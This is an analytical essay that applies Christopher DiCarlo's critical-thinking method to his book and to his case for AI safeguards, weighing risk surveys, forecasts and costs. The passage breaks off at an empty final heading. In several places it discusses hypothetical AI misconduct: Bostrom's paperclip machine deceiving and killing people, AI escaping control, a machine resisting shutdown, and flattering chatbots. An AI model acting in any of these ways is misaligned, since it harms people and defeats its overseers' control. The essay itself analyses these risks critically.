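# Christopher DiCarlo's Critical-Thinking Method and the Debate over AI Risk

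## What does Christopher DiCarlo teach about critical thinking?

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher of science and ethics who taught critical thinking for more than twenty years before he turned to the risks of artificial intelligence. His best-known book, *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass* (2011), is a popular guide to reasoning. He also lobbied politicians and school officials to put critical thinking into Ontario's high schools, and won a pilot project in three of them. In a 2024 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for the Good Men Project, DiCarlo recalled that in the 1990s he tried to build a machine that would draw inferences better than people do, but couldn't find financial or political backing. ChatGPT brought him back to AI. He is now Senior Researcher and Ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a UK-based think tank on AI risk and governance, and in January 2025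 he published *Building a God*, on the ethics of AI and the race to control it.

That later work relies on four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. DiCarlo contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which is limited to one kind of task. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. DiCarlo does not always distinguish it clearly from AGI. He told Jacobsen that AGI would be "superior to humans in every way", which fits superintelligence better. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. He illustrates this with the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a spaceship ordered to keep a girl safe kills a stranger who frightens her and then, after she forbids killing, paralyses the next one. An existential risk is a risk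 of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

### The six parts

DiCarlo calls his method the ABCs of critical thinking. The letters A to F stand for Argument, Bias, Context, Diagramming, Evidence and Fallacies. He set it out for schools in *Introducing Standardized Critical Thinking Skills to Ontario High School Students* (2015), an article in the magazine *Humanist Perspectives*.

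DiCarlo defines an argument as a conclusion together with at least one premise offered in its support. He asks students to picture it as a house, with the conclusion as the roof, the premises as the walls, and assumptions as the foundation. These assumptions are the underlying claims, often unstated, on which the premises rest. The picture is useful because most disputes focus on the premises, but someone can accept every stated premise and still find the argument unsound because of an unstated assumption.

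DiCarlo names three ways premises can support a conclusion: deduction, induction and abduction. He describes deduction as moving from premises to conclusions, which is true of all reasoning. On the usual, stricter definition, the conclusion of a valid deduction must be true if its premises are. Induction works from frequencies. For example, if the bus has been late on nine mornings out of ten, it will probably be late tomorrow. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet street at dawn and concludes that it rained overnight. Induction and abduction can lead to false conclusions even when every premise is true, since the ten mornings may have been unusual and a street-cleaning lorry also leaves the road wet.

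DiCarlo defines bias more broadly than most psychologists do, as any biological or cultural influence on how a person takes in information and acts on it. Biological influences include genetics, emotions, age and health, while cultural ones include family, religion, friends, media and education. He compares these influences to filters. Everyone is biased in this sense, so calling a person biased does not refute anything they have said. He tells students that the hard part is admitting the biases that may distort their own reasoning.

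DiCarlo uses "context" to mean the background facts and circumstances needed to interpret a claim fairly. A critic who ignores them is likely to attack a straw man, a misstatement of someone's view. He gave an example in Point of Inquiry's *Christopher diCarlo* (2012), a podcast interview recorded during that year's American presidential campaign. Barack Obama had said that business owners do not succeed alone, then talked about the infrastructure and the people that came before them. According to DiCarlo, Fox News played only the one line and attacked that. His definitions of a straw man are slightly inconsistent. Under Context, it begins as a misinterpretation, which may be innocent, but under Fallacies he describes it as deliberate. The first definition is more practical because a listener can seldom prove intent.

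Diagramming puts the house on paper, and DiCarlo supplies a checklist for it:

1. Find the conclusion and underline it. If the speaker has left it out, as advertisers do with "Buy this product", supply it.
2. Circle the indicator words. "Since" and "because" usually announce a premise, "therefore" and "hence" a conclusion.
3. Bracket and number the main premises.
4. Write a legend, rewording the premises where that makes them clearer.
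5. Draw the house, with the conclusion on top.
6. Consider what the premises assume.

Whatever is left over he calls noise, which may or may not supply context.

DiCarlo teaches that how much evidence a claim needs depends on the claim, citing Carl Sagan's maxim about extraordinary claims and David Hume's advice to proportion belief to the evidence. He describes four kinds of evidence. Anecdotal evidence is one person's experience. As a warning, he gives the example of the celebrity Jenny McCarthy, who concluded from her son's case that a vaccine had caused autism. Legal evidence is generally testimony under oath. He treats intuition as a hunch set off by cues and does not find it dependable, because two people's hunches can conflict and neither person can show who is right. He holds that scientific evidence gives premises their greatest strength.

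DiCarlo explains the scientific method with a toaster. Someone puts in two slices of bread and later finds them untoasted. Perhaps the toaster is unplugged, the power is out, or a part has failed. Each guess yields a prediction (if the power is out, nothing else will work in that socket either), and a failed prediction eliminates the guess. A successful prediction confirms the guess only for now, and the investigator still has to ask whether another explanation fits equally well. DiCarlo also allows for suspending judgement when there are too few data to decide.

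For anyone faced with a study instead of a toaster, he has five questions:

1. Who conducted it?
2. Why did they conduct it?
3. Who paid for it?
4. What was the method, including the size of the sample and how well it represents the wider group?
5. Could other scientists, under similar conditions, repeat the finding?

Three of the five concern people and motives, and a student could misuse them. A suspicious funder is a reason to read the methods more closely, but rejecting a result because a drug company funded it would be an ad hominem by DiCarlo's own definition.

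A fallacy is an error in reasoning. DiCarlo counts more than 150 informal ones, covers 24 in his book and picks eight for high schools. Besides the straw man and the ad hominem (attacking the person instead of the argument), they are:

- confirmation bias, seeing only the information that supports what one already believes;
- the false dichotomy, which offers two options as if there were no others;
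- problems of language, such as euphemism and vague or ambiguous terms;
- post hoc reasoning, which takes one event to have caused another merely because it came first;
- the red herring, a deliberate change of subject;
- the slippery slope, the mistaken belief that a first step must lead to a bad end.

The word "mistaken" matters in that last entry because warning that one step will lead to another is not a fallacy if the steps really do follow.

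### Fair play, and a worked case

Alongside the six parts, DiCarlo gives five "Rules of Fair Play", which concern conduct more than logic. First, a fair thinker acknowledges her biases and works out how they filter the world. Second, she gathers enough facts before taking a position. Third, she takes account of the context of those facts, for which DiCarlo supplies a formula: "All things considered, this is what I now believe." Fourth, she accepts that people with different biases will disagree about many issues. Fifth, she stays open to revising her position, as the word "now" in the formula already implies.

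An example, not one of DiCarlo's, shows how the parts fit together. A couple switch their cat to a cheaper food. Within a week the cat vomits twice, and one partner says, "The new food is making her ill, so we should go back to the old one."

The *argument* has a conclusion, that they should go back to the old food, and a main premise, that the new food is making the cat ill. That premise rests on the two incidents. Both partners have a *bias*, since the speaker disliked the switch from the start and the partner who proposed it likes saving money. The *context* is that it is spring, the cat is shedding, and she brought up hairballs last spring too. When they *diagram* all this, with the conclusion on top and the incidents underneath, they find at the bottom an assumption neither had stated, that the cat would have been fine on the old food.

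They can test this. Their *evidence* so far is two anecdotes. They can check whether she vomits food or hair, and they can put her back on the old food for two weeks. If she keeps vomiting, the new food is probably not the cause. If she stops, it could still be because she finished shedding in the same two weeks, so they would need to try the new food again. The most likely *fallacy* is post hoc, with a false dichotomy behind it, since they could choose a third food. If they find hair, they will believe on balance that the food is harmless, but will reconsider if she vomits without bringing up hair. They cannot use the six parts to decide how much risk to the cat the saving is worth.

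### The 2011 book and its reviewers

Four years before the article, DiCarlo's *How to become a really good pain in the ass* (2011) gave each of the six parts its own chapter. Those chapters make up the first of the book's three sections. The second covers Socrates and the ancient Skeptics, Greek philosophers who collected standard patterns of argument for suspending judgement. The third covers five questions that DiCarlo calls the Big Five. He considers "What can I know?" the most important. Another is "How should I behave?", and the remaining three concern why people exist, what kind of thing a person is, and what eventually happens to each of us. He presents natural answers to each question alongside supernatural ones.

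He told Point of Inquiry that he wrote the book because none of the textbooks he came across dealt with these questions, and because people's answers to them influence their views on abortion, law, health care and economics. A tenth-anniversary edition followed in 2021. He teaches much the same tools in a later book, *So You Think You Can Think*, which Publishers Weekly called a "useful guide".

Reviewers liked the first part best. The New York Journal of Books reviewer found it a very clear account of logical argument and how to spot its flaws. Seniye Groff, in the Portland Book Review, singled out the material on bias, which includes a worksheet for listing one's own, but thought the book too detailed and historical for anyone who just wants a process to apply. The publisher's description quotes the library magazine CHOICE as saying the book could become the foundation of a course.

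Paul Taylor, writing in the British magazine *The Skeptic*, was the least impressed. He welcomed another sceptical book but compared it with Diane Halpern's much older textbook *Thought and Knowledge*, which he judged broader and more detailed, extending to decision-making, problem-solving and creativity. He also criticised the pictures, which include a photograph of a teapot to illustrate Bertrand Russell's imaginary orbiting teapot and a chart of natural systems that treats academic disciplines and physical objects as the same sort of thing. The lack of a chapter on decisions is a more serious flaw than the pictures, because the couple with the cat could find out what was probably true and still not know what to do.

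The New York Journal of Books reviewer objected that DiCarlo recognises only if-then reasoning, which would exclude Thucydides and Hegel from critical thinking. This objection has less force against the 2015 article, which includes abduction (inference to the best explanation) alongside deduction, because historians use abduction when they explain why a war broke out. The "Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge" is DiCarlo's account of how natural and cultural systems interact to produce complex outcomes. The reviewer called it an interesting worldview but not a rigorous argument by the standards of the book's opening chapters. The reviewer also complained that the book ends by arguing against religion, with little patience for people who combine a religious and a scientific view of life. One Goodreads reader, an agnostic, thought the third part was out of place and likely to put off people who wanted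 the skills but were not yet ready to apply them to their faith.

### Is the method neutral?

DiCarlo says his purpose is to teach students how to think, not what to think. He told Point of Inquiry that he lets his students know early which side he is on, because he finds it disingenuous when professors hide their views, and that neither his students nor his readers have to agree with him. The setting was not neutral either when he spoke about the book in Saskatoon in August 2011, since The Sheaf reported that the hosts were a group previously called the Saskatoon Freethinkers.

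His advice in the same podcast on talking to religious people is harder to reconcile with the rules of fair play. He said to begin by showing interest and asking friendly questions, which will lead the other person to a contradiction. His example was a God who knows everything yet leaves people free to choose, which he called impossible. Drawn as one of his houses, that argument rests on the assumption that nobody can freely make a choice that someone else already knows about. Religious philosophers have disputed this since Boethius in the sixth century. The assumption may well be right, but DiCarlo did not state or defend it.

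DiCarlo's naturalist outlook enters his critical-thinking tools mostly through evidence. A Jesuit could teach argument, context, diagramming and nearly all of the fallacies unchanged. DiCarlo ranks scientific evidence first and wants more of it for extraordinary claims, but what a person finds extraordinary depends a good deal on what they already believe. This hardly matters for toasters and vaccines, since most religious people would rank the evidence as he does. It matters more for "How should I behave?", because no amount of evidence can answer that without a premise about what is worth valuing, and none of the six letters in his ABCs stands for values. In 2012 DiCarlo hoped science could help fill this gap by measuring the harm that actions cause. By the time of *Building a God*, he was teaching the ABCs in the same chapter as ethical theory.

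## How does he apply that teaching to AI ethics?

DiCarlo wanted to build a reasoning machine long before he began warning about them. During his PhD in the 1990s, he worked on a project called OSTOK, named after his Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge. According to Bernstein's *Building a God*, a write-up of a talk DiCarlo gave to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara in about 2025, he wanted the machine to help legislators by drawing inferences that people miss. He took the idea to academics and politicians, hoping it would bring Canada recognition. They all liked it, but none of them funded it.

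He told Jacobsen that this "inference machine" would have worked on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and climate change. He also worried about what it might do, so he planned to "box" it so that nobody could hack in and it could not get out. He drafted an accord for the United Nations or some independent organisation to develop. It would require everyone building such a machine to register what they were doing and where, work openly, and answer for the results. A body with the power to punish could stop any company or country that went too far too fast.

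After that, DiCarlo says, he intended to spend the rest of his life promoting critical thinking. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he decided that very powerful AI was more like four years away than forty. (By the Santa Barbara talk, he was saying a hundred instead of forty.) He had still been discussing AI before the release. Payne (2022), in *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity?*, summarises a podcast from that August in which DiCarlo talked about OSTOK and how to avoid a robot apocalypse. He and the host soon found that the hardest question was what they would want a perfectly functioning AI to do, which is a question about values, and the ABCs do not cover values.

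### The fourth chapter

DiCarlo's *Building a God* (2025) has two halves of three chapters each. The first half, "AI and What You Should Know", covers the history of AI, its benefits and its harms. The second, "AI and What You Can Do About It", opens with chapter 4, "Critical Thinking and Ethical Reasoning". DiCarlo told Jacobsen that the chapter covers argument, bias and context before ethical theory. This order makes sense because someone who gets the facts about a system wrong will misjudge it under any ethical theory.

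DiCarlo's old case for OSTOK is a good test of the *argument* step. He reasons that people build telescopes to see far and microscopes to see small, so they should also build big brains to think better. Drawn as one of his houses, the argument would have that recommendation as its conclusion and the way other instruments have extended human abilities as its premises. It assumes that the brain would be an instrument in the same sense, one that does nothing until somebody points it at something. DiCarlo rejects that assumption. He told Jacobsen that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons, which are "dormant things" that people have to operate. Confining the machine would repair the argument, but the argument would then depend entirely on the confinement working.

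DiCarlo counts media among the cultural influences on how people think, so *bias* about AI can come from films. Someone who grew up with *The Terminator* may find killer robots too easy to believe in, while someone else may dismiss a sound warning because it resembles the plot. In *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, a 2025 essay in Humanist Perspectives, DiCarlo asks humanists to examine their own biases and say what they actually know about AI. He responds to the charge of science fiction by saying that he and his colleagues thought the same until ChatGPT appeared. This explains why he changed his mind, but it doesn't show that he was right to.

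He uses film images more freely than his own rule would suggest. In Santa Barbara he quoted *Jurassic Park* and described the brooms in *Fantasia*, which flood the place after Mickey Mouse orders them to fetch water. With Jacobsen he compared the companies' confidence to that of people who have King Kong in chains. He also said that he and his colleagues were trying to get Keanu Reeves, the star of *The Matrix*, as a spokesman for AI safety. The brooms help explain how an order can go wrong, but not how often it will. The King Kong comparison implies that the companies will lose control, since Kong breaks his chains in the film.

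In the essay's last note, DiCarlo discloses that he gave the second part, on AI, to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to combine his style with Carl Sagan's and Christopher Hitchens's. The views are presumably still his, but Claude may have written some of the more alarming phrasing.

### Present harms and the largest ones

The *context* of any claim about AI risk includes the harm that AI already does. DiCarlo complained to Jacobsen that governments talk mostly about biased systems, misinformation and lost jobs, and pay less attention to existential risk. In the Santa Barbara talk he included all of these in a list of ten harms, with existential risks tenth. One entry involved a call he had received in his son's voice. The caller claimed to have been in a traffic accident, and DiCarlo saw through the deception only when he asked for the boy's middle name. Another entry concerned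 a bank whose algorithms, he said, had refused mortgages to people of colour because of their ZIP codes.

A list like that doesn't show how its entries are related, which matters to anyone deciding what to worry about. The fake phone call was a serious harm, but it isn't evidence that AI will disobey people, because the software did exactly what a criminal wanted. Chatbots that flatter users when they should correct them are better evidence, because their makers didn't intend that behaviour, and DiCarlo's essay treats this as a small case of misalignment. Job losses could happen even if machines were perfectly obedient. The race between companies is already under way, and it could make the largest risks worse if it leads developers to skip precautions.

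Sorted this way, present harms and existential risk are compatible concerns. A reader can want banks to stop discriminating and also want superintelligence kept under control, so a writer who makes her choose between them is offering a false dichotomy. She may still have to choose where to put her time and money, which requires some view about what matters most.

### The ethical step

DiCarlo asks readers who think some use of AI is right or wrong how they "ground" that belief, and offers several ethical theories for doing so. Utilitarians (his example is the philosopher Peter Singer) want the greatest good for the greatest number. Defenders of rights reply that people have dignity and autonomy, and that nobody may sacrifice them or use them merely as a means, however many others would benefit. Virtue ethicists look at character, and often at a golden mean between two opposite faults, as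 courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

DiCarlo discussed therapy chatbots in Santa Barbara, and the three ethical approaches would judge them differently. He said that some bots already outperform human therapists in blind studies, and that there are too few therapists to meet demand. He also said that bots are not yet ready for suicidal patients and give an illusion of caring. A utilitarian would weigh the people helped against those harmed, and might well approve of bots for mild anxiety. A defender of rights would insist that patients know they are talking to a machine and agree to it. A virtue ethicist might worry about someone who confides in a bot every night and stops calling her friends, but would also see a fault in refusing useful help out of pride. DiCarlo suggests using bots as first responders, which all three could probably accept with conditions.

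He also looks for a principle the different systems share, and proposes the golden rule, which he finds in some form in religions worldwide. He derives a no-harm principle for AI from this rule. He told Jacobsen that the machine would not want to harm itself and "therefore, it shouldn't harm others".

The argument rests on the weak assumption that the machine cares what happens to it. A robot vacuum cleaner does not mind when its owner switches it off, so the golden rule would give it no reason to leave a hospital ventilator running. A machine that did mind would have a reason to spare others, but also a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of DiCarlo's greatest fears. People who want a harmless machine would do better to aim for harmlessness directly than to rely on the golden rule.

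### Machines built to harm

Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for a no-harm principle because they are built to do harm. In Santa Barbara, DiCarlo included them in his list of existential risks and said that Chinese drone swarms are already working together. A reader could apply his steps to such a weapon as follows.

Suppose a navy is considering a ship's gun that chooses its own targets and fires without waiting for a person. The navy's argument is that missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to react. The unstated assumption is that the gun will fire only at missiles. The navy is biased by wanting its ships safe, and a critic may be biased by picturing *The Terminator*. Context matters because the gun is much more dangerous near an airport than in the middle of an ocean.

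The gun can satisfy the no-harm principle as long as it shoots down only missiles, which have no crew. When a piloted aircraft attacks, firing kills the pilot, but holding fire may let him kill the sailors, so the gun could obey the principle and still let many people die. A utilitarian would compare the deaths on each side, including those in any extra wars that governments start because fighting has become easier for them. A rights theorist would ask whether the pilot has forfeited his rights by attacking, and whether anyone may leave that judgement to a machine. Virtue ethics hardly applies to the gun, but it can be used to judge an officer who switches it on and leaves it unattended.

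On any of these views, "do no harm" needs exceptions, and somebody has to write them. That may be possible for the ship's gun, but a drone swarm that an army builds to hunt soldiers would need an exception for the very job it was built to do. For the swarm, the principle works better when applied to people than to the weapon, because an engineer can refuse to build it and governments can agree not to buy it.

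### Ethics for people and ethics for the machine

DiCarlo himself draws this distinction, telling Jacobsen that people need an ethics to guide how they develop AI and must also decide which principles to instil in the "God" they are building. His 1990s accord concerns the ethics guiding people who develop AI. *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025) also addresses that ethics by calling for technologists to bring moral reasoning into their work.

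DiCarlo's standard illustration of how an AI could cause harm is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers tell an AI to make paperclips as efficiently as it can. At first everyone is pleased. Then the raw materials run low, and the AI, which has no other purpose, deceives and kills people to use the material in their bodies. DiCarlo explains that the engineers told the AI what to do and forgot to add "but don't do this".

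A rule for people usually fails because somebody breaks it, and a regulator can fine or shut down the offender. A rule for machines can fail even when the machine follows it, as the paperclip machine does, because the rule is incomplete. By the time anybody notices the gap, punishment may be useless. DiCarlo also thinks a superintelligence would bypass Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans, "in an instant". The same worry applies to any golden rule he would put in their place.

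Making an AI follow its user's wishes does not settle whose values it should follow. DiCarlo imagines North Korea obtaining a powerful AI and ordering it to shut down its enemies' electrical grids. If the AI obeys, it is aligned with its user but disastrous for everyone else. If it refuses, its makers have given it values that override its user's, and someone had to decide what those values should be.

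### Two objections from Publishers Weekly

Publishers Weekly's review of *Building a God* contains two objections, the more damaging of which concerns that choice. The reviewer accepts DiCarlo's criticisms of plans to program "human values" into AI, such as the difficulty of saying who decides which values count and what acting on them would mean, but finds that he offers nothing better. The reviewer also objects that the focus on AI is "almost completely lost" in the fourth chapter, which has sections on cultural relativism, religion and morality, and Thomas Hobbes.

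DiCarlo's stated aim partly justifies the chapter. He told Jacobsen that he goes through critical thinking and ethics so that people can work out for themselves whether what is happening in AI is good or bad, and for that they need general tools that aren't specific to AI. The topics are relevant too. Cultural relativism bears directly on whose values a machine should have. Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a common power, which is roughly what DiCarlo wants the AI companies to do. But an author can teach a general tool and apply it to AI on the same page, and if a professional reviewer lost track of the argument, many of the general readers DiCarlo is writing for probably will too.

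The aim does not answer the complaint about alternatives. Readers who reach their own views will reach different ones, leaving an engineer who asks what to put into the machine with more answers and no way to choose among them. A criticism can be sound without offering a replacement, and under DiCarlo's method no one could reject it for lacking one. But in his book he sets out to ask how to build a superintelligent machine that only ever helps people, so the lack of a replacement is a large gap.

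DiCarlo mostly offers ways of managing without an answer. The reviewer notes that he calls for government regulation. In May 2025, he told The Second City, a comedy company with its own podcast, that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, and that a single defector could ruin the outcome for everyone else. With Jacobsen, he discussed limiting each powerful system to one task, such as planning a trip to California, so that it could never have other goals. Such a system would need far fewer values than a godlike one. But DiCarlo himself reports the objection that someone will eventually want one machine that does everything, and he offers little beyond the golden rule for that machine.

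## Does his case for AI risk meet his own standards?

DiCarlo's case for controlling AI holds up fairly well under his own tests, but some of the claims he makes for it do not. He gave the parts of the argument at different points in a long 2024 interview with Jacobsen. The house below is a reconstruction from those parts, using the labels DiCarlo teaches, C for the conclusion and MP for a main premise. The argument needs the assumptions marked A, though he might word them differently.

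| Part of the house | Reconstructed claim |
|---|---|
| Roof (C) | Enforceable safeguards should be in place before anyone builds AGI. |
| Wall (MP1) | If developers keep adding computing power and data, they may reach AGI. |
| Wall (MP2) | Nobody knows how an AGI will behave. |
| Wall (MP3) | Estimates of the chance of serious harm run from 5 to 20%. |
| Wall (MP4) | If an AGI escapes human control, there may be no second chance. |
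| Foundation (A1) | Safeguards would make the harm less likely. |
| Foundation (A2) | They would cost less than the harm they avert. |
| Foundation (A3) | Governments can bind every serious developer in time. |

The wording of MP3 and MP4 helps his case. He said that with AI "you don't get a second chance", while MP4 is the weaker claim that there may not be one. He also gave a 5 to 20% chance of "harm to humankind" and "nasty stuff", which could mean anything from a long blackout to extinction. He teaches students to catch vague terms like these. In the surveys that produce such numbers, respondents estimate the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, so MP3 has to mean that too.

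MP2 and MP3 are consistent if "nobody knows" how a machine will behave means only that nobody is certain. A doctor can give a patient a one in ten chance of dying without knowing whether she will die. But the doctor can base that estimate on other patients, while nobody has seen an AGI, so there is no obvious way to put a percentage on how one will behave.

MP1 is more disputed than DiCarlo suggested. He told Jacobsen that "everybody is on the same page" about AGI arriving if progress continues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that superintelligence is many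 innovations away, if it is possible at all.

However, researchers' forecasts have moved sharply earlier. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. DiCarlo's argument also doesn't need scaling alone to succeed, because any route to AGI would support it. He describes two rival camps, one that would give AI a body and one that would link a thousand systems that learn from each other.

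### Between Andreessen and Yudkowsky

DiCarlo describes a debate between two extremes. He puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at one end and says Andreessen's camp has "absolutely no concerns" because people have controlled earlier technologies. He puts Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the other and paraphrases his view as "we're screwed no matter what". DiCarlo calls himself a realist and asks how to reason under uncertainty from somewhere between the two.

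DiCarlo's paraphrase of Yudkowsky is close to a straw man. DiCarlo adds that Yudkowsky wants to shut AI development down, which would be pointless if nothing anyone did mattered. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) claims that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. People could still avoid this by not building it. Perhaps DiCarlo was being brief and meant that nothing would save people if they built smarter-than-human AI.

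Lying in the middle also doesn't make a position more credible. If one engineer says a bridge is safe and another says it will collapse, sending a half-loaded lorry across is not a sensible compromise. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become enormously powerful, so the line between them has no place for people like Newport, who doubt it. *VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts public claims about AI along three dimensions instead of one (valence, effectiveness and trajectory), which lets it separate hype, doom, denial and normalcy.

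DiCarlo told Jacobsen that the unworried are in the minority and named several prominent "doomsayers" on the other side. But many respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues were optimistic and still saw a real chance of disaster. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Their view is close to the realism DiCarlo claims for himself.

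### Where the 5 to 20% comes from

DiCarlo gave Jacobsen no source for his range, but it fits the averages in that survey. Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction or comparable outcomes in four ways. The median answers were 5% or 10%, and the means ran from 9% to 19%. The survey is therefore a good subject for the five questions DiCarlo asks about any study: who did it, why, who paid for it, how it was done, and whether others could repeat it.

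Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, which O'Donovan and colleagues say focuses on existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, she writes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that the answers disprove this. Someone hoping to disprove that assumption might want high numbers. She doesn't name the funders there, but says that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, at about $50 each. None of this refutes the survey's results, but it is a reason to examine the method closely.

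The survey's method is fairly good. The AI Impacts team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply, so the team looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. The team had run nearly the same survey in 2016 and 2022, with similar medians.

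Repeating a survey can show that an opinion is stable, but a stable opinion can still be wrong. Grace and her colleagues point out that the respondents are experts on AI but have no special skill at forecasting. Their median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing a catastrophe, but 10% for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, and a coherent group would not have produced that result.

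Professional forecasters gave much lower numbers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, and skill at short-term prediction may not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century. Still, DiCarlo said he was taking "all the estimations", so he has to include these.

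Individual estimates are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Answers can depend as much on how the question is asked as on who is asked. Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

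O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger and newer survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 responses analysed. They think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were the most common worries. This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because a researcher can put the risk at 5% and still worry most about something else.

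The larger survey is also easier to fault on method. Its reported response rate is 7.6%, but AI Impacts gives it as 4%. The figures differ because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, while the analysed responses came from 4.3%.

MP3 therefore needs rewording. Informed groups have given estimates from well under 1% to 10% or more, and DiCarlo's range covers only the upper part of that span. Whether this weakens his conclusion depends on what safeguards cost and how well they work.

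### What the paperclips can show

DiCarlo uses Bostrom's paperclip machine, which kills people for raw materials, to explain how an AI with a harmless goal could do terrible harm. The story works as a counterexample to the claim that only a malicious machine could be dangerous. That claim is about all machines, so one coherent story about an indifferent machine is enough to refute it.

The story can't show how likely any of this is. It assumes that the engineers build a machine with a single fixed purpose, that it becomes able to outwit everyone, and that nobody stops it in time, and each assumption needs its own evidence. Grace's survey provides a little. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is how the paperclip story starts. Taking action to gain power was the only one of the eleven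 traits in that part of the survey whose median answer was below an even chance.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk criticising Bostrom's argument, describes a similar worry before the first atomic bomb test, when somebody asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Scientists at Los Alamos could calculate the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable equations for a machine's motives.

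When Jacobsen asked for more empirical support, DiCarlo said that three teams at Convergence Analysis were looking for it. He then described scenario modelling, in which people imagine what could go wrong and how to prevent it, and called this "the empirical stuff". By the standard of his broken toaster example, scenario modelling is only the second step. Imagining that the power is out is useful because it suggests a test, plugging in a lamp, but someone still has to carry out the test.

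### When safeguards pay

Neither DiCarlo's range nor the lower estimates settle whether to act. A safeguard is worth having if

probability × relative risk reduction × loss > cost.

The probability is the chance of catastrophe without the safeguard, and the relative risk reduction is the share of that chance the safeguard removes. A safeguard that cuts a 5% risk by one-tenth removes 0.5 percentage points. The same safeguard applied to a 0.1% risk removes 0.01 percentage points, so it is worth adopting only if it costs less than one ten-thousandth of the loss the catastrophe would cause.

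The table below cuts several estimates by one-tenth and counts only the about eight billion people now alive. It treats every catastrophe as killing all of them, which overstates the loss if people survive but lose control of their future.

| Estimate | Risk | Points removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.038 | 3 million |
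| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 0.3 | 24 million |
| Researchers' usual median, 2023 | 5% | 0.5 | 40 million |
| DiCarlo's upper figure | 20% | 2 | 160 million |

These are large numbers even near the top of the table, but a safeguard can also do great harm. Suppose the safeguard is a one-year delay. About 60 million people die each year, and DiCarlo himself once hoped that a reasoning machine would cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. If AGI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in six million deaths that AGI could have prevented. On these invented figures, the delay breaks even at a risk of 0.75%, so it is well worth it at 5% and a mistake at 0.38%. An audit that causes no delay would be worthwhile at either level of risk.

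*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a chance of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth ("p(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). DiCarlo has to answer that question too, because he wants AI's benefits as well as safety. He told Jacobsen that even a 5% risk deserves to be taken seriously and brought as close to zero as possible. He is right to take it seriously, but the goal of getting as close to zero as possible ignores cost, since the last fraction of a percentage point may be the most expensive to remove.

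The relative risk reduction is the weakest number in the calculation, because none of the surveys measured it and one-tenth is a guess. If safeguards don't work, the left side of the formula is zero however high the probability is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A rule that binds only the careful developers could raise the risk by letting a careless one finish first. So A1 depends heavily on A3, and DiCarlo gives more attention to the danger than to either.

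A more general objection to arguments of this kind is that counting everyone who might ever live makes the loss so large that almost any sacrifice looks small beside it. With ten thousand trillion future people at stake, cutting the risk by one part in a billion would save ten million lives on average. Someone could use that calculation to defend bombing a data centre or jailing researchers, and nobody can check whether doing so would really cut the risk by that much.

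The best reply is that DiCarlo doesn't need such calculations. If the risk is a few per cent, the danger to people now alive is enough to justify affordable safeguards, just as a family insures its house without considering its descendants. He can still demand evidence that a safeguard works, count the harm it does, and refuse to violate people's rights for a tiny gain in safety. This reply gets weaker as the probability falls. At 0.1%, with no evidence that the safeguard works, he would again be relying on the size of the stakes.

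### Advocacy, famous names and overstatement

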